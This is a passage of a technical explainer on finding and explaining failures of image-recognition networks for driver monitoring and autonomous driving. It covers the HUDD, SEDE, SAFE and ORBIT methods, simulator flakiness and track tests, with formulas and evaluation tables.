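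As a side effect, this measure favours layers with many clusters. The shares nⱼ/n already add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average, and dividing it by k lowers the score as the number of clusters grows. If the average is 6 in two layers, one with 10 clusters scores 0.6 and one with 20 scores 0.3, although the second layer's clusters are no tighter.

In one experiment, a network that classifies gaze direction failed on 5,371 simulated images, and HUDD sorted them into 16 clusters. An engineer who looks at five images from each cluster sees 80 instead of 5,371. In one cluster the pupil was barely visible, and in another the gaze angle was close to the boundary between two classes. A third contained eyes looking at the middle of the picture, a direction for which the network had no class. The network had given several different wrong answers for the eyes in this cluster, so HUDD does more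 than sort images by the network's output.

The method needs an adjustment for networks that output numbers. One network in the experiments locates 27 points on a face, such as the corners of the mouth. For each image, Fahmy and colleagues start the backward pass from the point with the largest error, because that point is the most informative about why the image failed.

### Measuring the distance to a cluster

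The clusters still consist of photographs without parameter values. To steer a simulator towards a cluster, a search has to know how close each simulated image is to it. SEDE takes one photograph as the centre of the cluster. This is the *medoid*, the photograph with the smallest average heatmap distance to the others. (An average of all the heatmaps would not correspond to any actual image.) The cluster's *radius* is the distance from the medoid to the photograph farthest from it. The normalised distance of a simulated image i is

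c(i) = h(i, medoid) / radius,

and SEDE counts the image as part of the cluster if c(i) is at most 1. If the radius is 0.10, an image at a heatmap distance of 0.08 has a normalised distance of 0.8 and is inside. An image at 0.15 has a normalised distance of 1.5 and is outside.

Dividing by the radius lets the same threshold work for tight and loose clusters, but it gives a single odd photograph a lot of influence. Suppose all but one photograph lie within 0.10 of the medoid and the other lies at 0.30. The radius is then 0.30, so the simulated image at 0.15 counts as being well inside the cluster.

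The network may get a simulated image inside the cluster right, even though it processes the image in a similar way to the failures that formed the cluster. SEDE therefore runs three searches for each cluster. The first finds varied images inside the cluster, whether or not the network fails on them. The second finds a failing image near each of these, and the third finds a passing image near each failing one.

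### Searching for varied images

Variety matters because a rule-learning algorithm can mistake a coincidence for a cause. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of a search that gets stuck producing blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees. Eye colour has no effect on the network, but the algorithm couldn't learn this from those images.

NSGA-II doesn't produce this variety, because its crowding distance spreads out the images' scores rather than their parameter values. An image also has no fixed score for variety, because variety depends on the other images in the set. Some earlier tools store a new image only if it differs from the stored ones by more than a threshold, but each cluster would need its own threshold, and finding it would take several searches.

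SEDE instead uses an algorithm called PaiR, for "Pairwise Replacement". It gives each image a score, which it tries to minimise:

| Image i | Condition | F₁(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the cluster | c(i) ≤ 1 | 1 − d(i, nearest other image) |
| Outside the cluster | c(i) > 1 | c(i) |

Here d is the distance between the parameter values of two images. An image inside the cluster scores at most 1 and an image outside scores more than 1, so getting an image into the cluster always takes priority.

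PaiR generates several random populations and starts from the one that contains the best image. It creates offspring by crossover and mutation, as NSGA-II does, and considers them one by one, starting with the best. While any member of the population is outside the cluster, a better offspring replaces the worst member. Once all members are inside, PaiR compares each offspring only with the member most similar to it. Suppose that member is 0.02 away from its nearest neighbour, while the offspring would be 0.05 away from the nearest of the remaining members. The offspring's score of 0.95 is lower than the member's 0.98, so the offspring replaces the member and the population becomes more varied. PaiR recalculates the scores after every replacement, because each one changes which members are nearest neighbours.

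### The formula for parameter distance

Fahmy and colleagues define the distance between two lists of parameter values, v and w, as

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖).

This is cosine *similarity*, which is 1 for identical lists and smaller for different ones. If used as written, the formula would reverse the purpose of the search. Two identical images would have a "distance" of 1 and a score of 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible, so PaiR would fill its population with copies. The second and third searches, which are meant to find nearby images, would find distant ones.

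The mistake is probably only in the notation, because the same article elsewhere uses the term "cosine distance" and treats higher averages of this quantity as a sign of more variety. Fahmy (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*, repeats the formula unchanged. Anyone who implements the method should use d(v, w) = 1 − cos(v, w), which is what d means in the rest of this explanation.

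Even the corrected formula compares only the proportions between parameters. A head turned 20 degrees with the lamp at 40 and a head turned 30 degrees with the lamp at 60 have a distance of zero if these are the only two parameters. Such an exact match is unlikely with 13 or more parameters, but those with large values, such as angles in degrees, can outweigh those with small ones. If some values are negative, d can also rise to 2, while the scoring in the next two searches assumes a maximum of 1. Rescaling every parameter to run from 0 to 1 fixes the problems with large and negative values, but the formula still compares only proportions.

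### Searching for failing and passing neighbours

The second search treats each image that PaiR found as a separate target, so with 25 targets, every candidate image receives 25 scores. Lower scores are again better. The score for a target p is as follows.

| Image i | Condition | F₂(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, closest to p, network wrong | c(i) ≤ 1, nearest target = p, f(i) ≠ y(i) | d(i, p) |
| Inside, closest to p, network correct | c(i) ≤ 1, nearest target = p, f(i) = y(i) | 1 + (1 − L(i)) |
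| Inside, closest to another target | c(i) ≤ 1, nearest target ≠ p | 2 + d(i, p) |
| Outside | c(i) > 1 | 3 + c(i) |

As before, f(i) is the network's output and y(i) is the correct output. For networks that output a number, "wrong" means off by more than the tolerance. L(i) is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct answer. Among images the network gets right, it favors those closer to a mistake. The raw loss has no upper limit, but if L is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the added constants keep the cases in order.

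The third search looks for a passing image near each failing image q. It doesn't require the image to stay inside the cluster, because some clusters may contain no passing images at all. With g(i) = |1 − c(i)|, the distance from the cluster's edge, the score is:

| Image i | Condition | F₃(i) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to q, network correct | nearest target = q, f(i) = y(i) | d(i, q) |
| Closest to q, network wrong | nearest target = q, f(i) ≠ y(i) | 1 + L(i) + g(i) |
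| Closest to another failing image | nearest target ≠ q | 2 + d(i, q) |

The term g(i) draws the search towards the edge of the cluster, where passing images should be more common. If an image is far from the edge, the second case can give a worse score than the third. This overlap is deliberate, because such an image is no more useful than one near the wrong target.

Fahmy and colleagues write L as "entropy" in their formulas and describe it as a measure of uncertainty. That description fits the second search but would be misleading in the third, because a network can become less uncertain by growing more confident in its wrong answer. The loss avoids this problem because it depends on the correct answer, which the simulator supplies.

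Both searches use a modified NSGA-II. The standard version tends to struggle with more than three objectives, because few images are then better than others overall. SEDE needs only one good image for each of its 25 objectives, not a single image that does well on all of them. The modified version therefore gives an infinite crowding distance only to the image with the best score on each objective, while the standard version also gives one to the image with the worst score.

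### One image, from start to finish

Suppose a cluster contains photographs of turned heads with one side of the face in shadow. PaiR has found a simulated image inside this cluster, with the head turned 45 degrees and the lamp straight ahead, at 0 degrees. The network classifies it correctly. This image is both the target of the second search and its starting point. The table shows some variations the search might try, with invented values for the distances and losses.

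| Head | Lamp | c(i) | What happens | F₂ | New best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0° | 0.95 | Correct, L = 0.3 | 1.7 | Start |
| 45° | 120° | 1.4 | Outside the cluster | 4.4 | No |
| 25° | 0° | 0.9 | Closer to another target, d = 0.05 | 2.05 | No |
| 45° | 20° | 0.87 | Correct, L = 0.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 45° | 50° | 0.7 | Wrong, d = 0.06 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 45° | 35° | 0.8 | Wrong, d = 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes |

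Once the network fails, with the lamp at 50 degrees, the score no longer depends on how badly it fails. The search then looks for a failure closer to the original image and finds one at 35 degrees. The third search starts from there.

| Head | Lamp | c(i) | What happens | F₃ | New best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 35° | 0.8 | Wrong, L = 0.8 | 2.0 | Start |
| 45° | 32° | 0.85 | Wrong, L = 0.7 | 1.85 | Yes |
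| 45° | 25° | 0.86 | Correct, d = 0.002 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 45° | 30° | 0.86 | Correct, d = 0.001 | 0.001 | Yes |

In the resulting pair of images, the head is at the same angle and only the lamp has moved, from 30 to 35 degrees. The correct answer depends only on the head, so it is the same for both images. The change in lighting therefore caused the difference in the network's output, at least in the simulator and at this head angle.

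In practice, mutation often changes several parameters at once, so most pairs will differ in more than one parameter. Fahmy and colleagues limit this by lowering the crossover probability from 0.7 in the first search to 0.3 in the second and third. At the end, SEDE discards any image from the second search that the network gets right and any image from the third that the network gets wrong.

### From matched images to a rule

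Each cluster now has a table of simulated images with known parameter values, about half of them failures. SEDE passes this table to PART, the rule-learning algorithm that produced the head-pose rules. With a population of 25, the table has at most 25 failures and 25 passes. This is a small sample for a simulator with 13 or 23 parameters, even though matched pairs are more informative than random images.

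Because PART leaves out conditions that matched images share, such as the turned head in the example, SEDE adds the range of each omitted parameter among the failing images. This can make the expression too narrow, because parameters that have no effect also get ranges. If the values of one such parameter, such as eye colour, are spread evenly at random among 25 failing images, the lowest and highest will on average span 24/26, or 92%, of the full range. That hardly matters for one parameter, but with 20, the ranges together cover only about 0.92²⁰, or roughly a fifth, of all combinations. An engineer who used the complete expression to estimate exposure could then greatly underestimate it. PaiR's preference for variety should widen the ranges somewhat. Engineers can also generate images just outside each added range and drop the range if the network fails there just as often.

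### What the method requires

SEDE needs the network's weights and activations for relevance propagation. A carmaker that buys a closed system from a supplier may not have access to them. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) presents SAFE, a method that forms the clusters without this access. SAFE describes each failing image with features from a separate network trained on general photographs, and groups images with similar features. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues compared 99 ways of forming clusters in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), and suggest combining the best one with SEDE in future work.

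According to its documentation, the code that Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues released can work with clusters from any source. But using other clusters does not remove the need for the network's internals, because all three scores include c(i), which is a distance between heatmaps. An engineer would also have to replace this distance, for example with a distance between SAFE's features. Avoiding heatmaps would also save computation when there are many failures. The 5,371 failing eye images form 14.4 million pairs, and HUDD has to compare the heatmaps of every pair at every layer.

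The simulator must be able to reproduce whatever makes the network fail on the photographs. For one cluster, SEDE found images inside the cluster but none on which the network failed. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the cause was jewellery, which their simulator cannot draw. In the HUDD experiments, two clusters of head images had visible white teeth in common, and none of the training images showed teeth. A person looking at the clusters can notice the teeth, but no rule can include them because they were not in the list of simulator parameters.

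The simulator also has to supply the correct answer for every image. This is easy for head direction, which follows from the head angles. The more detailed of the two simulators could not supply the positions of the 27 facial points, so Fahmy and colleagues could test the network that predicts them only with the simpler simulator. Labels derived from simulator parameters can also create failures. If a head counts as turned from 10 degrees onwards, a network that gives the same answer at 9 and 11 degrees will be wrong about one of them, and the resulting rule will describe the labelling threshold more than any weakness in the network.

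Simulators in other fields provide even less information. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, note that PANGU, a simulator widely used by space companies, produces images of planets but doesn't label the type of ground in each part of the image. Their method, ORBIT, instead looks for signs of trouble in the network's behaviour. For example, it flips an image of Mars from left to right and checks whether the network's output flips with it. In their experiments, searches guided by such signs found failures about as severe as those found by a search that used the true labels. The same idea might guide SEDE's searches. Learning a rule is harder, because PART needs to know whether the network failed on each image, and the flip check misses failures where the network makes the same mistake on an image and its mirror image.

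### How long the searches take

Fahmy and colleagues used two simulators from IEE, a company that makes sensing systems for car interiors. All three searches ran for 100 rounds with a population of 25.

| | IEE-Faces | IEE-Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 | 23 |
| What they control | Camera, lamp position, head angles, choice of face | Lamp position, direction and colour, camera height, head angles, age, gender, eyes, skin |
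| Time per image | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Varied images (PaiR) | 40 hours | 200 hours |
| Failing neighbours | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| Passing neighbours | 20 hours | 100 hours |
| Total per cluster | 80 hours | 400 hours |

Drawing an image and running a search both take five times as long with IEE-Humans, so drawing images seems to account for nearly all of the search time. A faster simulator, or several copies running in parallel, would therefore shorten the searches far more than a faster search algorithm would.

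The three searches for a cluster have to run one after another, which takes more than three days with IEE-Faces and almost 17 with IEE-Humans. Searches for different clusters are independent and can run at the same time. The head-direction network tested with IEE-Humans had 11 clusters, which would have taken about six months on one computer but could have taken 17 days on 11 computers.

Looking at five photographs from each of those clusters takes only a few minutes, so it makes sense to do this first. The searches can then be saved for clusters whose cause is unclear, or for which the safety analysis needs numbers, such as the angle at which a shadow starts to cause failures.

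## How well image-based explanations have worked

In 2022, Fahmy and colleagues evaluated SEDE on three networks for monitoring drivers. Two classify which of nine directions a head is facing. The third locates 27 points on a face, and its output counts as correct if the average error is below 4 pixels. All three were trained on simulated images and then on real ones. Each network failed on about 200 to 250 real test images, and HUDD sorted these failures into 31 clusters.

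### From 31 clusters to 26 rules

PaiR, the search for varied images, produced at least one simulated image inside 27 of the 31 clusters. NSGA-II did so for 23 clusters. DeepNSGA-II, a variant that keeps an archive of varied images and replaces weak members of the population with random ones, did so for 26. PaiR's lead of one cluster over DeepNSGA-II means little, but PaiR also kept more of its images inside the clusters. After 200 hours with the IEE-Humans simulator, all of PaiR's images were inside, compared with 84% for DeepNSGA-II and 75% for NSGA-II. NSGA-II's images were also nearly identical to one another.

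The four clusters that PaiR missed all came from networks tested with the simpler simulator, IEE-Faces, and Fahmy and colleagues attribute the misses to its small number of parameters. A fifth cluster, the one that may involve jewellery, dropped out because SEDE found no failing images for it. The rule tests therefore covered only the 26 clusters that the simulators could recreate.

### What the rules predicted

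For each rule, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images with random parameter values within the rule's limits. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on 500 random simulated images.

| | Head direction, IEE-Faces | Head direction, IEE-Humans | Facial points, IEE-Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules tested | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Accuracy on real test images | 51.7% | 51.0% | 80.1% |
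| Accuracy on random simulated images | 87.0% | 85.2% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy on images from the rules | 6.2–79.8% | 34.0–66.6% | 2.0–39.2% |
| Increase in failure rate | 1.6–7.2 times | 2.3–4.5 times | 1.1–1.7 times |

The drop in accuracy was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 rules. (Some of the published p-values cannot be right. For the facial points, a drop to 30.0% has a far smaller p-value than a drop to 27.0%. Recalculating from 500 images on each side still gives 25.)

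The rules differ greatly in strength. The best rule for the first head network describes a region where the network fails on 94% of images. Under the weakest rule, the failure rate is 20%, compared with 13% for random images. The networks were still right on most images under 11 of the 26 rules, even though these conditions make failure more likely. A manufacturer that excluded these 11 conditions from the operational design domain would mostly be excluding images that the network gets right.

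The facial-point results are harder to interpret. This network failed on 57% of random simulated images, so even images generated from a meaningless rule would mostly have caused failures. It failed on only 20% of real images. It evidently has trouble with simulated faces that it doesn't have with photographs, and the rules may partly describe that trouble.

The head networks have the opposite problem. The one tested with IEE-Faces was right on 87% of random simulated images but only 52% of photographs. For five of its seven rules, it was right more often on simulated images that fit the rule than on the photographs. Something in the photographs causes failures that the simulator mostly doesn't reproduce, and a test on simulated images cannot show whether the rules capture it.

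The failures may have to do with the person photographed. All the real images used to test the head networks show one person, and all those used to train them show another. The public dataset contains 20 people, but the other 18 sat too far from the camera to resemble a driver filmed inside a car. Because the test person's face has the same shape in the failing and passing photographs, comparing them cannot show whether face shape matters. The clusters might also look quite different for another person.

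Fahmy and colleagues tested the rules only on simulated images. They could also have tested each rule's conditions on head angle by holding some photographs back and checking whether the network failed on those whose measured head angles met the conditions.

### Whether a rule describes its cluster

A rule can produce many failures without describing the ones in its cluster. Fahmy and colleagues checked that SEDE's images were closer to the centre of each cluster than random failing images. On average, they were 81% and 55% closer for the two head networks and 25% closer for the facial points. But these images came from the first search, before the rules existed. An image drawn from a finished rule could lie outside the cluster and make the network fail in a different way.

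One cluster of the IEE-Humans network is hardly distinct from failures in general, since SEDE's images had an average heatmap distance of 0.107 from its centre, compared with 0.126 for random failing images. It was the only one of the 26 clusters in which no simulator parameter varied much less than it does in random images. Even so, the network's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 50.2% under the conditions described by the cluster's rule. The cluster probably contains a mixture of failures, and the rule describes conditions in which the network does badly for several reasons.

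Most clusters look better. In 20 of the 26, at least a quarter of the parameters had less than half their usual variance, as one would expect if the failures depended on a combination of conditions, such as a head angle and a lamp position.

### Clustering without the network's internals

SAFE groups failing photographs by appearance, and an engineer then has to name the cause. It shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, and VGG-16, a general-purpose network, converts the image into 4,096 numbers. SAFE reduces these to 256 and finds dense groups of images with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that can find groups of any shape.

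Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *SAFE*, compared the method with HUDD on networks tested with simulated images, so they knew the parameter values behind each failure. They listed values near which failures are more likely, such as the gaze angle at which one direction class ends and the next begins, and counted how many of these values the clusters covered.

| | SAFE | HUDD |
|---|---|---|
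| Values covered, gaze | 92% | 71% |
| Values covered, head direction | 80% | 60% |
| Values covered, drowsiness | 64% | 50% |
| Time to form clusters | 2.5–3.5 minutes | 16–65 minutes |
| Memory | 0.8–74 MB | 3,551–78,641 MB |

SAFE's main weakness is that it uses no information about what the network relied on, and two photographs can look alike even though the network failed on them for different reasons. HUDD uses this information but did worse on every measure in the table.

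Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 ways of forming clusters by planting known causes of failure, such as poor lighting or a misconfigured camera, in the images for six networks. With the best methods, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared the same cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the planted causes. The methods also worked for causes behind fewer than 10% of the failures. This is stronger evidence than SEDE's rule tests because the causes were known in advance. However, the methods group images by appearance, and poor lighting changes the appearance of the whole image, while a natural cause may be less visible.

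The best combination in that study replaced SAFE's method of reducing the numbers with UMAP and kept DBSCAN. *ClusterXplain* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) turned this line of work into a tool with 36 combinations. An engineer can try several on the same failures. If a group of photographs stays together under most of them, it is less likely to be an accident of one algorithm.

### More realistic images

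Better clusters don't help if the simulator's images look too different from photographs. DESIGNATE, which Attaoui and Pastore describe as the forerunner of their ORBIT method, addresses this with a generative network. The simulator produces a map that labels every pixel, for instance as sand or rock, and the generative network turns the map into a realistic image. The map also provides the correct labels for a network that labels the ground in pictures of Mars.

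DESIGNATE uses NSGA-II to search for pictures that this network labels badly and that differ from those already found. To score the labels for each type of ground, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number that belong to that type in the map, the network's output or both. If the network finds 60 of 80 sand pixels and also labels 20 rock pixels as sand, the score for sand is 60/100. The search minimizes the average score over all types. It ignores pictures that are at least 70% sky, which would be easy to find but useless.

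The generative network in DESIGNATE must be trained on real photographs paired with label maps. ORBIT uses a network that learns from unpaired sets of simulated and real images, then converts the simulator's images directly into realistic ones, so it can work with a simulator that supplies no labels. In tests on one Mars network, the failures ORBIT found were as varied as those DESIGNATE found.

Both methods give engineers a set of pictures on which the network fails, but no rule. An algorithm could learn a rule from the simulator settings, but it would be of little use here because the Mars simulator takes only the rover's position and orientation as input. The rule would identify a place on an artificial map, much like the map coordinate in Kim and colleagues' rule for the traffic island.

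### Failures described in words

Researchers can use a vision-language model to look for causes that a simulator has no parameter for. CLIP, a well-known example from OpenAI, was trained on captioned pictures to place images and phrases in a shared space, so that a picture of a truck lies close to the words "an image of a truck". In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to examine an image classifier with ten classes, such as trucks, ships and dogs.

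The researchers first fitted a formula that translates the classifier's internal representation of an image into CLIP's space. They then checked whether the translated representation was closer to "wheels" or to "wings", and did the same for every pair of 18 concepts. Comparing the results for correctly and wrongly classified trucks shows which concepts the classifier handles badly.

The translation also helps to locate the fault. A classifier has an *encoder*, which turns pixels into the internal representation, and a *head*, which turns the representation into a class. If CLIP can still classify the image correctly from the translated representation, the information was there and the head is probably at fault; otherwise, the encoder probably is. The classifier got 163 of 5,000 test images wrong. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly from the original images, and the method attributed 61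 of those errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

Hu and colleagues concluded that the classifier has particular trouble with wheels and text on trucks. The evidence for this is thin. The largest differences, of 25 to 45 percentage points, come from only eight encoder errors on trucks, so two images are enough to make a difference of 25 points.

Their test of fault location is more convincing. They deliberately damaged a few neurons in the encoder, and the method attributed 4,271 of the resulting errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head instead, it attributed 4,571 errors to the head and 101 to the encoder. But when they damaged only one block of layers inside the encoder, it wrongly attributed 3,064 of 4,247 errors to the head.

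An explanation in words also depends on the list of words it draws from. Hu and colleagues took theirs from experts who had already labelled the dataset. If the list had lacked "jewellery", the explanation would have missed the suspected cause in the driver images, just as the simulator did. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) uses a much larger collection of concepts from general photographs. For each concept, it calculates how likely the network is to fail on training images that show that concept. It uses these failure rates, along with other signals such as the network's uncertainty, to choose which new images to label. An engineer could also use the rates to identify possible causes of failure, although a concept can have a high rate merely because it often appears with the real cause.

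The vision-language model that describes the images can also be wrong. Hu and colleagues had to leave out the 18 images that CLIP misclassified. *FailSAE* (2026) finds that when such models fail, their internal representations shift from concepts specific to the correct class towards ambiguous or stylistic ones. If blur causes both the network and the vision-language model to fail, the description may be wrong for the failures it is meant to explain.

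### Do the explanations help people?

Fahmy and colleagues did not ask engineers to use SEDE's rules, so their evaluation cannot show whether the rules lead to better decisions than looking at the photographs. For SAFE, Attaoui and colleagues cite some evidence from their own earlier user study, in which five random images per cluster were enough for people to identify the cause correctly.

Other groups have had less encouraging results. In *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella showed software engineering researchers ten handwritten fives that a network had misread. Each came with three explanations. Two highlighted the pixels that had mattered most, and the third gave measurements of the digit's brightness, slant and gaps. The respondents found none of the three plausible in 37% of their answers. They accepted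 the measurements, the explanation most like SEDE's rules, in 24%. For film reviews that a network had misjudged, they rejected all the explanations in only 13% of their answers.

The methods also disagreed about which failures belong together. On average, they agreed about as much as they would if one method grouped 100 images together and another put 23 of them elsewhere. So a neat set of clusters doesn't prove that the failures have the causes they suggest.

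Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind HUDD and SEDE. The heatmaps helped people notice some features that a network responds to, but hardly helped them predict its output for new images. This result doesn't count directly against SEDE, which doesn't show its heatmaps to anyone. Explanations should still be tested on whether they help people predict a network's output, because an engineer has to judge conditions that are not in the test set. Balayn and Yang, in *Faulty or Ready?*, note that little is known about how practitioners search for failures in vision models.

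### Choosing an approach

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many failing photographs, causes unknown | SAFE or ClusterXplain | Groups for a person to inspect |
| Simulator can vary the suspected cause, and the safety analysis needs a threshold | SEDE | A rule with numbers |
| Failing images came from a simulator | Rule learning on the recorded settings | A rule with numbers |
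| Simulated images look too artificial | DESIGNATE, or ORBIT if the simulator supplies no labels | Realistic failing images |
| Suspected cause is missing from the simulator | Vision-language model | Concepts to investigate |

Engineers can combine these options by clustering the photographs first, looking through each cluster, and running SEDE's long searches only for the clusters they still can't explain.

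### How a false explanation would show

The simplest sign of a poor rule is that images drawn from it fail little more often than random ones. One of the facial-point rules, for example, lowered accuracy only from 43.2% to 39.2%. A rule can pass this test and still describe the wrong failures, so engineers should also check whether the new images fall inside the cluster. Rerunning the searches from different random starting points also helps. If one run produces a rule about the lamp and another produces a rule about the camera's height, at least one of the rules is incomplete.

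*ProbeAgent* (2026), which deals with failures of AI agents rather than image recognition, suggests two stricter tests. It compares each description with the most similar failures outside its group, and a description that also fits those is too broad. It then tries the descriptions on failures held back from the start. For driver images, engineers should also hold back correctly classified photographs. For example, if a rule attributes failures to heads turned more than 50 degrees, and 80% of the held-back failures show such heads, that is weak support for the rule if 75% of the correctly classified photographs show them too.

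*TRUE* (2026), which studies reasoning errors in language models, tests a suspected cause by adding it to problems the model had solved and removing it from problems the model had got wrong. If the cause is real, adding it should produce errors and removing it should prevent them. SEDE's matched pairs provide a similar comparison in the simulator, where moving a lamp by a few degrees can turn a failure into a pass. To test the explanation on a real driver, engineers would have to retake the photograph with only the lamp moved.

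## Checking whether a simulated failure is real

Engineers can retake a photograph of a driver with the lamp moved in a few minutes, but repeating a simulated collision with a real car takes a closed track, a dummy and a crew. They can do this for only a few of the failures that a search finds, so they need easier checks to filter out failures that exist only because of the *reality gap*, the difference between what happens in a simulator and what would happen in the world.

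### Where a simulator and the road differ

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports several kinds of disagreement between a simulated car and a real one. The table adds a few others.

| Source of disagreement | Example | A way to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Image appearance | Road markings look different from real ones | Run the network on real and simulated pictures of the same place |
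| Sensor model | The simulated lidar returns fewer points | Compare the raw sensor data for the same scene |
| Vehicle physics | The simulated car turns more sharply than the real one | Send both cars the same steering and braking commands |
| Other road users | Simulated drivers don't react as people do | Replay the paths from a real test in the simulator |
| Timing | The driving software runs on a different computer in the car | Measure the delay in the car and add it to the simulation |
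| Randomness | Rounding errors shift a vehicle slightly | Repeat the run with identical settings |

Differences between the simulator and reality that are hard to see can still change a verdict. In the pedestrian example, the simulated car driving at 14 m/s meets the 1-metre requirement with 0.7 metres to spare. If the real car's computer takes 0.1 seconds longer than the simulated one, the car travels another 1.4 metres and breaks the requirement, however realistic the simulated images are.

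Small errors can also add up. An extra delay of 0.04 seconds lengthens the car's stopping distance by 0.56 metres, and brakes that deliver 5.85 m/s² instead of 6 lengthen it by 0.42 metres. The car still stops in time with either error, but not with both. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, make the same point about simulators built from separate models, some from suppliers. Each model may be accurate enough by itself while the combined simulator is not.

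One remedy they review is *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how strongly each uncertain setting affects the result. In the Morris method, a version of this analysis, engineers start from a random combination of settings, change one setting at a time by a fixed step and record how much the result changes, then repeat this from other starting points. With p settings and r starting points, the method takes r(p + 1) runs, so five settings and ten starting points take 60 runs. A setting with a large average effect is worth measuring on the real car. If the effect varies a lot between starting points, it probably depends on other settings, as the effect of a delay depends on the car's speed.

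### When the same scenario passes and fails

Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without being changed. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each in the CARLA simulator, using a driving network whose own randomness they had ruled out as a cause. In 40 of the scenarios, the number of rule violations changed from run to run. In one, the tested car met another car at a four-way junction. It got through safely in some runs, but in others it got stuck or hit the other car. When they repeated the experiment with a different driving network in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, none of the 200 scenarios was flaky.

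Osikowicz and colleagues suggest several causes. A simulator does many things at once, such as drawing images and moving traffic, and the order in which it finishes them can vary. Some programs also schedule their work by the real clock, so the outcome depends on how fast the computer is. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A tiny shift in position may then decide which car reaches a junction first.

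In the flakiest scenario, the car drove through a street barrier in every run because of a bug, but the number of collisions that CARLA recorded varied from zero to five. The verdict therefore changed between runs, and an engineer would notice that the drive looked the same each time only by watching the recordings.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) compared five combinations of simulator and driving system, again with ten runs per test. Four combinations had to meet four requirements: staying in the lane, keeping away from other vehicles, keeping away from fixed objects and reaching the destination. The fifth only had to stay in its lane on an empty road. The table shows the range across requirements.

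| Simulator and driving system | Random tests | Tests that both passed and failed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, lane keeping only | 1,000 | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so flakiness depends heavily on what the scenario contains. A single flakiness percentage for BeamNG or CARLA would therefore mean little.

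Discarding flaky tests, as some researchers do, is probably a mistake. A driving system that hits a cyclist in three runs out of ten has a problem that engineers should investigate. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of tests it found to be flaky. But when Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests, only one showed something physically impossible, a street that disappeared under the car. The others showed unstable steering or ordinary variations, such as a car that sometimes failed to move off after a red light.

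Flakiness also distorts a search. In single runs of 1,000 random tests, Pylot came too close to another vehicle in 19. When Amini and colleagues ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, they counted 66 failures. Since 64 tests gave both verdicts on this requirement, it seems that hardly any failed every time. Ten runs per test also take ten times as much simulation, so the comparison doesn't show that repeating old tests finds more failures than trying new ones. (The corresponding counts for CARLA's built-in driver can't all be right. They show 645 failures with ten runs per test and none with one, although only 66 tests gave both verdicts.)

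If a scenario fails in 30% of runs, a single run misses the failure 70% of the time, while ten runs all miss it about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). Ten runs still leave the true failure rate uncertain. At 95% confidence, it could be as low as 74% if all ten runs fail, or as high as 26% if all ten pass.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests would give different scores when repeated. The classifiers reached F1 scores of 82% to 96%, so engineers could reserve most repetitions for the tests predicted to vary.

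Repetition deals only with randomness. If the simulated brakes are too strong, they are too strong in all ten runs.

### From the simulator to the track

Fremont and colleagues tested failures from a simulator on a test track in California. In their scenario, a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, pauses and walks on. They simulated 1,294 variations on a digital copy of the track. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of the simulations. They then repeated seven of the variations with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

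| Result in the simulator | Variations | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe ones | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and unlike unsafe ones | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five confirmed failures, the car hit the dummy. These results are encouraging, but the simulator matched the track less well on distances than on verdicts. For one variation, the smallest distance was 4.8 metres in the simulator and ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five track runs. Some of this spread arose because the track crew had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

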